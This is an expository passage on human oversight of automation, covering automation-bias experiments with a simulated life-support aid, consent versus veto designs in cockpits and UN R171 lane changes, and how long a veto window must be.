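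Someone who receives no diagnosis knows that the work is still to be done, but someone who receives a wrong one has a plausible answer and must find a reason to doubt it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) associate missing advice with complacency and incorrect advice with automation bias. They examine both at the first failure after a run of correct performance.

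### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

Manzey and colleagues tested wrong advice directly. The 56 participants in their first experiment were engineering students who had never used the simulation. They spent one 4.5-hour session learning to identify and manage every fault, and all passed a test on the procedures. On the second day, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 14.

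One group worked without an aid. The other three had a program that named the cause of each fault. In the first of these, participants planned and carried out the recovery themselves. In the second, the program also listed the necessary actions. In the third, it showed both the diagnosis and the list, and after the participant confirmed them, it did everything else, including the manual control during the repair. Because it required confirmation, this most automated version was a consent design, at level 5.

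Each participant completed five 40-minute blocks with six regular faults in each. The three aided groups had their program only in the second, third and fourth blocks. The program correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults in those blocks, but it named the wrong cause for an extra fault at the end of the fourth. The researchers had told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair.

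| Group | Time to a correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range | Got the seventh fault wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Slower than the aided groups | Longer than in the aided groups | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, list and execution after confirmation | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

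The times are averages for the blocks with correct diagnoses. The oxygen figures exclude one person in the diagnosis-only group and three in the group with the list because of technical problems.

Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the seventh fault correctly, so it cannot have been unusually hard. The aided groups had the same training and could open the same gauges, but they saw a wrong diagnosis on the screen, and 18 of the 42 people in those groups followed it.

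The aid was still useful overall. Participants with the aid diagnosed about 100% of the regular faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. By a rough estimate, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people did better without it. If a share *w* of its diagnoses is wrong and people follow 43% of the wrong ones, they get 1 − 0.43*w* of all diagnoses right, which falls to 91% when *w* is about 0.21.

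That estimate counts every error as equally bad, which is unrealistic if one wrong repair can cut off the oxygen. It also assumes that people would keep following 43% of wrong diagnoses no matter how often they encountered them, but in the second experiment, people who had seen the aid fail followed far fewer.

### Whether more automation makes wrong advice worse

The three aided groups did not differ significantly in commission errors, although Manzey and colleagues had expected the most automated aid to produce the most. The group with the most automation made the fewest, five compared with six and seven in the other two. With 14 people in each group, one person changes a group's result by seven percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

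Two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues discuss did find such a difference. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version only identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, while the other also recommended what to do. Wrong information from either version made the pilots perform worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended an action. Ericka Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a military command task, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific decision as the best.

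These experiments compared aids that gave different amounts of advice, whereas consent and veto designs can show the same diagnosis and the same planned action. In the Berlin experiment, the closest comparison to consent versus veto is between the group that received a list of actions and the group whose aid also carried them out. Seven people in the first group and five in the second followed the wrong diagnosis, which is no evidence that automatic execution made people more likely to do so.

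The most automated aid did, however, make its users quicker to accept its diagnosis. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis, so the most automated one had no advantage in identifying faults, but its users sent the correct repair order about eight seconds sooner on average than the other aided groups. They also spent significantly less time on verification than the diagnosis-only group.

Participants with an aid skipped more of the necessary steps when the fault was more complex, completing 97.6% of them for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity and 91.1% for the most complex. The groups differed only on the most complex faults, where users of the most automated aid completed significantly fewer steps. Most of these users opened the necessary gauges but tended to leave out the additional interventions. Manzey and colleagues point out that this group never had to operate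 the controls during a recovery, and suggest that the habit of not operating them carried over to its checking.

A spacecraft crew might do the same. Opening two gauges is easy, but changing the oxygen flow and waiting for the effect takes longer, and the crew may worry about making things worse. If such a test is the only way to distinguish a leaking valve from a drifting sensor, people are most likely to skip the checks that would reveal a wrong diagnosis.

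Users of the most automated aid, which had automatic execution, also had some difficulty when they lost it in the fifth block. They kept the oxygen in range slightly less well than they had in the first block, whereas the other two aided groups, which had practised manual control in between, did considerably better than before. The users who lost automatic execution were no slower at diagnosing faults, so their difficulty was only with manual control. The effect was weak, but it is relevant to vetoes because a crew that stops a wrong action still has a fault to manage, and may have to do by hand what the system has always done for it.

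### Three routes to the same error

Participants may have made the 18 commission errors because they did not check the aid's diagnosis, or because they saw the contrary evidence and trusted the aid anyway. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's 1999 definition of commission errors includes both possibilities. Manzey and colleagues found evidence of a third, in which people look at the contrary evidence without taking it in.

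In the valve example, a crew member who takes the first route never opens the flow gauge. On the second route, the crew member sees that the flow is normal, realises that this contradicts the message and decides that the controller must be right. On the third, the crew member opens the gauge, looks at it for a few seconds and closes it without registering the number.

The researchers used the click records to separate the first route from the other two. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 11 had opened them all.

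While the aid was right, people who would later make the error spent about as long on each reading as those who would not. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, people who noticed the mistake spent much longer on each reading than before, while those who made the error kept to their usual pace. They would probably have slowed down too if they had seen the contradiction and explained it away, so Manzey and colleagues suspected that most of them had not noticed it.

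A second experiment tested this with 88 other engineering students, all of whom used the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis. The participant then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the important ones related to each other. Eleven participants had followed the wrong diagnosis.

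| Route to the error | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 7 of 18 | 6 of 11 |
| Opened them all but could not report them correctly | Not measured | 4 of 11 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | Not measured | 1 of 11 |
| Opened them all, whether or not they could report them | 11 of 18 | 5 of 11 |

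The one person who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for following the aid. Of the four who had looked at everything but could not report it correctly, three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. A standard flow would have fitted the fault the aid had wrongly proposed. Only four of the 77 people who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

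Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at. They cite similar behaviour in a flight simulator, where pilots looked at the indicator showing the mode of their flight management system and still got the mode wrong.

The questionnaire leaves another explanation open. The three people who misreported the nitrogen flow gave the value that the wrong diagnosis implied. They may have briefly noticed the low flow and then reconstructed a normal one from the diagnosis they had just accepted, or the diagnosis may have led them to misread the gauge. Manzey and colleagues consider confirmation bias unlikely in the first experiment, because the participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right. Under any of them, opening the gauge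 did not lead these people to an independent judgement.

This limits what a designer can learn from recording an operator's actions. A log of which gauges the crew opened during the veto window would reveal people who had checked nothing, while one that records only "not vetoed" would not. But 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis in the two experiments had opened every necessary reading, so an investigator with such a log would have classed their acceptance as checked agreement.

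A rule that forces the operator to open certain gauges would have the same weakness. It might help the 13 who had not looked at everything, but not the other 16, who had already opened those gauges. Asking operators to enter the reading, or to predict it before they open the gauge, might make them pay attention to the value. The Berlin experiments tested neither measure, and both would use up part of the veto window.

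### What people learn from seeing the aid fail

The second experiment also tested whether earlier experience changes how people respond to a wrong diagnosis. Half of the participants received a wrong diagnosis for the first fault of the session. Within each half, participants then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the critical wrong one, which made four groups of 22. The researchers told everyone that the session would last five 30-minute blocks, so nobody could guess when it would end.

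| Earlier experience in the session | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Had seen one wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Participants who saw the aid fail once at the beginning had a much lower error rate at the end, a statistically significant difference. The number of correct diagnoses in between had no significant effect. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to become more careless after a longer run of correct advice, because they would learn from each unnecessary check that checking has no benefit. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, three people erred after the longer run and six after the shorter one, but this difference could easily be chance.

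Before each block, the researchers asked the two groups with long sessions how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not decline as trust returned. People who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen it.

The gap between 97.4% and 92.0% looks small compared with the gap in commission errors, between 4.5% and 20.5%. One possible reason is that the averages include some people who skipped a crucial reading. Another is that people who had seen the aid fail paid more attention to the readings they opened, which a count of clicks would not measure.

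The type of failure people experience in training matters, however. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missing alarms later relied less on the alarm function and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and followed wrong ones just as often.

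People apparently learned to distrust a particular part of the system rather than the system in general. A crew that has once seen the life-support controller miss a pressure drop may watch the pressure more closely but still accept a diagnosis of "valve leak" without question. Training for a veto design should therefore include wrong diagnoses that the crew has to catch, because showing them that the controller sometimes misses faults would teach them to watch for missed faults, not to question its diagnoses.

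Manzey and colleagues report that 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, and 21% did in another experiment from the same laboratory. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, among people who had not yet seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, 43% followed one across the aided groups of the first experiment and 20.5% did in the second.

These rates vary widely across closely related tasks and come mostly from small groups, so they give no dependable figure for a real control room. Differences in training may explain part of the variation. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same 88 students, describes about four hours of practice on the first day and a 45-minute test on the second, which people had to pass to take part. Participants in the first experiment had one day of training beforehand,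 and their test was a questionnaire.

Professional operators might do better than students because they know their plant and have more at stake, or worse because they work with the same system for years and may never see it make a mistake. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits which develop over months or years in practice had only a few hours to develop in the laboratory. In the second experiment, people showed no sign of being more careless after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but this is little evidence about the effect of several thousand.

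### No test yet of a wrong diagnosis against a veto clock

As Reichenbach and colleagues describe it, the aid in these experiments carried out its plan only "upon confirmation by the operator", so the experiments did not test a veto design. They measured the time until participants were "confirming or vetoing" the aid, but "vetoing" here meant rejecting a proposal, with no countdown running.

None of the experiments described here shows how often operators stop a wrong diagnosis that will take effect if they do nothing. Lorenz and colleagues used a veto clock, but the failure they tested was a complete loss of support, while Manzey and colleagues tested a wrong diagnosis with aids of which even the most automated needed confirmation.

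More recent research has moved closer to real plants but has not closed this gap. In a thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, Ung (2025) examines AI tools that help operators find the cause of a fault during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them. Part of the work covers how wrong AI recommendations affect operators' decisions, trust and workload. For this research, Ung developed PER4Mance, an open-access simulator based on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used model of a chemical plant. The tools support the operator's own diagnosis and are not veto designs.

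The 35.7% error rate of the most automated aid should not be used as an estimate for a veto design, because a time limit could raise it by letting the action proceed while people are still deciding. Five of the 14 participants with that aid followed the wrong diagnosis and nine did not. If three of those nine had needed longer than the veto window to decide, the wrong action would have gone ahead in eight of 14 cases (57%), even with everyone's judgement unchanged.

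The number three is invented, but the risk it illustrates follows from the timing data. People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. If a designer based the veto window on how long operators take over correct diagnoses, it would end before the people who had noticed something wrong finished checking.

A veto clock could also lower the rate. Participants in the 2012 experiments could finish sooner by confirming quickly, and users of the most automated aid did so. A fixed window removes that incentive, and the operators in the 2002 experiment spent more time checking. Extra time would most help people who had skipped a reading, and might do less for those who opened every gauge without taking in what it showed.

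## Asking for approval instead of allowing a veto

A designer who fears that a wrong diagnosis will still be uncorrected when the veto window closes can remove the countdown and make the controller wait for approval. The usual argument for this consent design has two premises: an operator must pay attention to an action to approve it, and an operator who pays attention will usually notice if the action is wrong. If both are true, fewer wrong actions take effect under consent than under veto.

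The conclusion is easier to defend than the premises, because requiring consent blocks wrong actions even when nobody is paying attention. Suppose the message "valve leak" is wrong and the screen has a single button, marked "Approve" under consent and "Keep open" under veto. If nobody presses it, the valve stays open under consent but closes under veto.

| What the crew does in the first 20 seconds | Consent | Veto |
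|---|---|---|
| Does not see the message | Valve stays open | Valve closes |
| Keeps comparing gauges | Valve stays open | Valve closes |
| Checks, and notices nothing wrong | Valve closes | Valve closes |
| Presses the button out of habit | Valve closes | Valve stays open |

Requiring approval protects a crew that is absent or undecided, because the action does not start without a response. It does not help a crew that has checked the message and found no fault with it, and it makes habit more dangerous, because pressing the button out of habit now starts the action instead of stopping it.

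Consent can therefore let through more wrong actions than veto only if the request for approval changes how people answer. In the earlier invented example, the operator answered 80% of wrong proposals and rejected 90% of those, so a veto design stopped 72% and let 28% through. If the operator answered every request on a consent screen, the rejection rate for wrong proposals would have to fall from 90% to below 72% for consent to do worse than veto.

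A fall that large is plausible. In the first of the two Berlin AutoCAMS experiments, 36% of the students whose aid needed confirmation approved a wrong diagnosis, which would be enough to cancel the advantage in this example.

### What airline pilots prefer

In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, 206 airline pilots compared three ways of sharing authority with cockpit automation: consent, in which the automation requests approval before acting; management by exception, in which it can start actions on its own; and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent and most often cited control as the reason. Olson and Sarter built on this survey in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999).

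Wanting control is a reasonable reason to require approval, but it is different from wanting to catch errors. A pilot can value having the last word without using it to check every proposal. The survey also asked only about the broader category of exception, not about veto designs specifically.

Pilots' preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when task criticality was low. The effect of low criticality makes sense because an error in an unimportant task does little harm and a stream of approval requests is a nuisance. Under time pressure or heavy workload, pilots presumably doubt that they will have time to answer. A serious fault in a spacecraft cabin, the case that matters here, combines high time pressure and workload, which favour exception, with high criticality, which favours consent.

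In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots (about 161) said that automation had surprised them at some time, and substantial numbers said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. A cockpit can have both problems if one control gives way to an accidental nudge and another resists a deliberate push. A veto button that was too easy to press would cause wrongful vetoes, and one that was too hard to press would cause missed ones.

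### Conflicts that pilots let through

Preferences are weak evidence of performance, so Olson and Sarter (2001) tested pilots in a simulator for *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. The automation needed the pilot's consent before it acted. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, the instructions that air traffic controllers give to aircraft. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught.

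The conflicts came in two types, which their 1999 paper defines:

- In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may contradict another restriction or regulation that applies to the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out badly. It does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

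Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not refuse or interrupt what the automation proposed. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, most of all those in which the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's dissertation on this research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), explains the result by describing two ways a person can notice that something is wrong. The person can form an expectation of what the system will do and look for departures from it, or the display can make those departures easy to see. Neither worked well, because the pilots had trouble predicting the automation's behaviour and the automation gave poor feedback about its goals and actions.

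Extra actions are hard to catch because the crew checks only for the action it approved. Suppose the life-support controller asks for approval to close a valve, and its closing routine also shuts off the supply to a second compartment. The crew will see that the valve is closed and have no reason to check the second compartment unless the screen mentions it. The controller runs the whole routine, although the crew knew only about the valve when it gave approval. A request for approval should therefore list everything that the action will change.

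Olson also found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems contributed to poor detection. The first is expected, since a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to examine the clearance. The second may be because a person has to understand a system fairly well to predict what it will do next, and people who distrust automation may know it less well. So even if an approval step keeps operators suspicious of the automation, that suspicion may not make them better checkers.

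The study weakens both premises of the argument for consent. Pilots decided on proposals without catching conflicts in them, even though the choice was explicitly theirs. But the study does not show that they would have done better with a veto, because every pilot worked under consent.

Pilots in the survey wanted to move from consent to exception when they were short of time. In the simulator, approvals were indeed a less reliable check under time pressure. Moving to exception would save pilots the effort of answering, but it would not restore the check that the approvals had failed to provide.

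### One operator, several aircraft

Asking for approval burdens the human more as the number of requests grows. Military researchers have studied this with operators who supervise several unmanned aircraft at once, and one of their experiments directly compares asking for approval (consent) with allowing a veto (exception).

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had 12 participants do a simulated target-acquisition task with one, two or four aircraft. Each participant worked under manual control, consent and exception. Some had a decision aid that was always right, others had one that was right 95% of the time, and none knew beforehand which they had. Consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and exception. The effect of the automation level on participants' ratings of workload, situation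 awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the aid.

This is the most direct evidence in favour of consent, but it is limited. Twelve people were split between two aids, so few of them ever saw a wrong proposal, and an aid that errs 5% of the time makes only one error in 20 proposals. Four aircraft may also be too few to show at what point consent stops working.

An operator can properly check only so many approval requests. If *n* aircraft each send a request every *m* seconds, and a proper check takes *t* seconds, then checking takes up a share *nt*/*m* of the operator's time. In a made-up example where each aircraft sends a request every two minutes and each check takes 20 seconds, four aircraft take up 80/120, or 67%, of the operator's time. Eight take up 133%, which is more time than the operator has. If the system requires approval, the operator then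 has to let requests pile up or approve them with less than a full check, whereas if it allows a veto, the unchecked actions go ahead. Any design that asks for approval has such a limit, and a designer can estimate it before building anything.

Cummings, Clare and Hart's later paper *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* examined how often automation should request a human decision. Operators supervised a network of different unmanned vehicles while software proposed new schedules at one of three rates. The researchers regarded collaboration as necessary because automation fails in situations its programmers did not foresee, but they expected collaboration to cause high workload. Frequent requests to replan did raise workload, and they led to poorer overall performance.

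### Defaults and the harm of doing nothing

An unsure operator may answer differently depending on what happens if they do nothing. Two lines of psychological research predict that fewer actions, both right and wrong, will go ahead when the operator must approve them than when the operator can veto them.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those told they were not donors unless they signed up, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% of those told they were donors unless they withdrew and 79% of those who had to choose without a default. Signing up corresponds to giving approval, and withdrawing to using a veto. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that people may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because it looks like a recommendation, or because giving up the existing state feels like a loss.

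Pressing a button takes little effort, though even that can matter to a crew that is already busy. The default probably implies a stronger recommendation in a control room than in the survey, because the controller presents a diagnosis as well as a plan. But organ donation is a matter of preference, and many people have no settled view on it, whereas whether a valve leaks is a matter of fact. Unlike the survey respondents, a trained operator who has seen a contradictory gauge reading has a reason to reject the default. The 40-point difference between signing up and withdrawing is therefore not an estimate of the default's effect on fault management.

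The other line of research concerns omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, described a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but had fatal side effects. Many participants treated a death from the vaccine as worse than a death from the disease, accepting the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000. Connolly and Reb (2003) disputed that such answers about vaccination show a bias.

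If operators have omission bias, it would favor opposite outcomes under the two designs. A crew that approves closing a sound valve causes harm by acting, while a crew that fails to veto the closure causes the same harm by omission. A crew in doubt would therefore tend to withhold approval under consent and let the countdown run out under veto. Consent would then be safer when the proposed action is wrong, and veto would be more effective when it is right.

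The bias may be weaker in professionals. Operators have a duty to intervene, so colleagues and investigators will treat a failure to act as a fault, whereas a parent answering a questionnaire faces no such judgment. Training can also teach a crew to consider how each outcome would affect the cabin rather than which button caused it. These arguments are not based on measurements, since the participants in the original studies were ordinary people answering hypothetical questions, with no countdown, live process or procedure to follow.

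Neither effect, however strong, helps with the failures in the 757 simulator. Omission bias can only make people hesitate over a risk they have noticed. The pilots who missed a conflict had no doubts, so they had no reason to withhold approval.

### Lane changes that wait for the driver, and lane changes that do not

Car makers face the same choice when they build systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for approving such systems in the countries that apply it. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the regulation distinguishes lane changes and other manoeuvres by who starts them. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command without any prompting. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes and the driver agrees, which is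 a consent design. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system gives notice and then starts unless the driver intervenes, which is a veto design.

The 2024 version named system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section for their detailed requirements blank. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports in *UN R171* (2024) that the 01 series of amendments added provisions for these manoeuvres. Under a United Nations notice (2025), those amendments became binding from 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs also records a vote of 41 to none in favour of a separate change, which removed the references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the original version to prevent misinterpretation.

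With the 01 series, the two designs compare as follows.

| | Driver-confirmed (consent) | System-initiated (veto) |
|---|---|---|
| How the system tells the driver | A specific visual signal | A visual signal; for a lane change, also a sound or vibration, unless the system judges that the driver has seen the signal |
| Notice | Enough time to confirm | Enough to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic |
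| Driver does nothing | Car stays in its lane | Car changes lane |
| How the driver refuses | By not confirming | By steering against the manoeuvre or switching the system off |
| System detects a disengaged driver | Car does not start the manoeuvre | Car does not start the manoeuvre |

For system-initiated manoeuvres, the length of notice must account for how complex the manoeuvre is and how many other road users are present. The system may shorten it if a collision is imminent, or if the message would conflict with information about a manoeuvre already under way. A contributor to Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, puts the minimum warning at three seconds before the car moves sideways. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 108 metres in that time.

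The driver can refuse a manoeuvre by steering or by switching the system off, which is possible at any time. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five kilograms. Steering during a manoeuvre ends it, unless the driver is assisting it or making a minor correction. The display must show whether manoeuvres can start automatically or only after the driver commands or confirms them. Otherwise, a driver used to being asked could wait for a request in a car that starts manoeuvres automatically.

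Under the rule on disengaged drivers, a car may not treat a driver's failure to respond as permission if its monitoring shows that the driver is disengaged. The A350, by contrast, treats a crew's failure to respond as a reason to act. The difference is sensible because staying in lane is usually safe, whereas staying at cruising altitude without cabin pressure is not. According to the regulation's introduction, the monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but currently cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. A driver who looks at the mirror without noticing the motorcycle in it therefore passes the monitoring check, much as some AutoCAMS participants opened the right gauge but did not take in the reading.

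Even after the driver confirms a lane change, the regulation does not allow the system to begin it unless the target lane is clear, the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and several other conditions hold. The system must also not knowingly propose a manoeuvre that would force others to brake or swerve unreasonably. The driver's approval therefore adds to the automatic checks instead of replacing them, which is a better use of consent than the two-premise argument suggests. The same checks are worth having under a veto design.

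Industry argues that a camera would monitor the driver, who would be warned and could stop the car from changing lanes. *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports this argument but objects that system-initiated lane changes blur the line between the driver's control and the car's. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, ETSC's automation expert Mütze adds that the driver would be responsible for a collision even though they had not made the manoeuvre. He wants system-initiated lane changes banned in supervised systems until scientists agree that they are safe.

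His objection about responsibility has some merit, but it also applies to consent if drivers confirm by habit. The stronger reason to prefer confirmation on the road is that waiting does little harm. A car whose driver ignores the request usually stays behind a slower vehicle and arrives slightly later, whereas a car that has misjudged a manoeuvre it started itself moves towards another road user if the driver doesn't respond. Pilots in the survey accepted exception more readily for less critical tasks, but a lane change brings only a small benefit and an error can be serious.

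Regulators are still revising both designs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 proposal would amend the paragraph on how long drivers have to confirm. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles has also sent forward, for a vote in June 2026, a draft 02 series that extends hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, in which the driver may stop supervising.

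## How long the operator should have to object

A driver may get as little as three seconds' notice of an automatic lane change, while the crew in the valve example gets 20 seconds. Whether either is enough depends on how long a person needs to recognize and stop a wrong action, and how long a correct one can be delayed.

### Two limits on the veto window

To stop a wrong action, the operator has to notice the announcement, verify the diagnosis, decide what to do and press the button. If these steps take times *N*, *V*, *D* and *P*, the veto window *W* has to be at least *N* + *V* + *D* + *P*.

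If the diagnosis is right, the harm comes closer while the clock runs. Let *H* be the time from the announcement until the harm occurs, and *A* the time the action needs to take effect. The window then has to end by *H* − *A*, which gives

*N* + *V* + *D* + *P* ≤ *W* ≤ *H* − *A*.

In an invented example, the crew needs 3 seconds to notice the message "valve leak", 20 to compare it with other gauges, 4 to decide and 1 to press the button, for a total of 28 seconds. The valve takes 5 seconds to close.

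| Leak | Harm occurs after | Window must end by | Windows that satisfy both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 minutes | 595 s | 28 to 595 s |
| Fast | 60 s | 55 s | 28 to 55 s |
| Very fast | 30 s | 25 s | None |

No window works for the very fast leak. With a compromise of 26 or 27 seconds, the crew would not finish checking and the valve would still close too late. The 20-second window of the valve example is too short for this crew however slow the leak is, so for a slow leak the designer would give up the crew's check without gaining anything.

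Better equipment can sometimes make a workable window possible. If the screen shows the flow reading next to the message, verification might take 10 seconds instead of 20. The crew would then need 18 seconds, and a window of 18 to 25 seconds would work even for the very fast leak. A faster valve would also help, because the system could wait longer before acting.

These times all vary from one occasion to the next, so a designer should not put averages into the inequality. If 28 seconds is the average, many crews will need longer. The lower limit should be long enough for nearly all operators to finish, and the upper limit should assume that the harm comes early. If a crew sometimes needs 45 seconds and the leak is fast, the designer can only set the time to object between 45 and 55 seconds.

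The upper limit also depends on the diagnosis the crew is supposed to be checking. If the pressure sensor has drifted and no valve is leaking, there is no harm to prevent, and the countdown makes the crew hurry for no reason.

### What the AutoCAMS times suggest

In the first Berlin experiment with AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system, Manzey and colleagues measured the time from the alarm to the correct repair order. With a working aid, groups averaged 21 to 29 seconds. A 10-second window would have closed before a typical check had ended, and a 20-second window would have been slightly shorter than even the fastest group's average.

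This is only an illustration, because those participants had no veto clock. They also had to pick a repair order from a menu, which takes longer than pressing a single button, and they might have worked faster with a countdown on the screen. But working faster could mean opening fewer gauges, and a window that people can meet only by skipping the check is below the lower limit.

Other features of the experiment make the averages too short for a real crew. The participants were sitting at the screen, but an astronaut might be in another compartment when the alarm sounds. The averages also come from trials in which the aid was right, and participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading.

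The A350's countdown can be shorter than such a check because it mainly tests whether anyone is able to respond.

### When another proposal arrives during the check

The inequality assumes that the operator can start checking each announcement immediately. Suppose that proposals arrive independently and at random, one a minute on average, and that each check takes 25 seconds. The probability that no new proposal arrives during a check is then e^(−25/60), or about 0.66, so about 34% of proposals are followed by another before the check ends.

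The operator in this example spends 25/60 of the time checking, or 42%, which looks like a comfortable workload. Four systems that each make a proposal every four minutes could produce it. Each system alone takes little of the operator's time, so someone who tested them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

The second countdown starts when the second proposal arrives, even if the operator is still checking the first. With a 40-second window, a proposal that arrives 5 seconds into a 25-second check has to wait 20 seconds. Checking it takes another 25 seconds, so the operator finishes 45 seconds after it arrived and 5 seconds after the system has acted.

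A standard formula from queueing theory gives the share of proposals for which this happens. The figures below assume that each check takes exactly 25 seconds and that the operator reviews the proposals in order, finishing every check even if the window has already closed.

| Veto window | Checks that end too late, four systems (one proposal a minute) | Checks that end too late, eight systems (two a minute) |
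|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 37% | 80% |
| 40 s | 25% | 73% |
| 60 s | 7% | 54% |

A 30-second window is longer than the check, but more than a third of checks end too late when the operator supervises four systems. With eight systems, over half end too late even with a 60-second window. The operator could still keep up with proposals on average, since checks would take up 83% of the operator's time.

Real faults are likely to be worse than random arrivals because one failure often sets off several alarms at once. A designer can reduce the problem by delaying the second countdown until the operator has dealt with the first proposal, if the second action can wait that long. This requires the systems to share their deadlines. If each system runs its own clock, no one has set how long the operator actually has to object.

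### When there is no time for a window

In some emergencies the upper limit is too short for any human check. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact. Airline pilots have a little more time. According to Inagaki, the TCAS collision avoidance system issues its instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and pilots are supposed to respond within 5 seconds.

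A level 6 system cannot act until its countdown ends. Inagaki points out that it therefore fails in any situation that becomes unrecoverable within two or three seconds of the alarm. For such cases he recommends level 6.5, at which the computer announces the action and carries it out at once. He considers it safer to let the computer act without delay unless a person can be guaranteed to do what is necessary within about a second.

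Japan's ATS-P train protection system works this way, sounding its warning as it applies the emergency brake. Another of his examples is lane-departure prevention in cars. When the car starts to drift out of its lane, the system sounds and displays a warning while it steers slightly or brakes the four wheels by different amounts to bring the car back. Electronic stability control does something similar when a car skids after a sharp turn of the steering wheel.

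The announcement at level 6.5 is meant to prevent automation surprise, the human-factors term for being baffled by what a machine is doing. It does not give the person a chance to object beforehand, but a driver who sees a lane warning as the steering wheel moves knows why it moved and can respond sensibly. At level 7 the explanation comes afterwards. Inagaki describes an emergency braking system that gives the driver no notice and displays a message once the car has stopped.

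The train and the lane system act on things they can measure fairly directly, such as the train's speed or the car's position between the lines. The life-support controller has to infer a cause from several readings, and closing a working oxygen valve may do more harm than nudging the steering wheel. So the lack of a workable window is not enough to justify level 6.5. When a human has too little time to catch a wrong diagnosis, the designer still has to judge whether the diagnosis is dependable enough to act on without a human check.

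### Too early to justify, too late to carry out

Even a window long enough for a proper check can leave the operator too little time to handle the underlying problem after objecting. Pressing the button keeps the valve open, but the crew must then use the remaining time to deal with whatever made the pressure fall.

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this problem in air traffic control. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when something went wrong, a form of management by exception. No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods wrote rules for one based on the proposals and gave practitioners an invented incident to solve.

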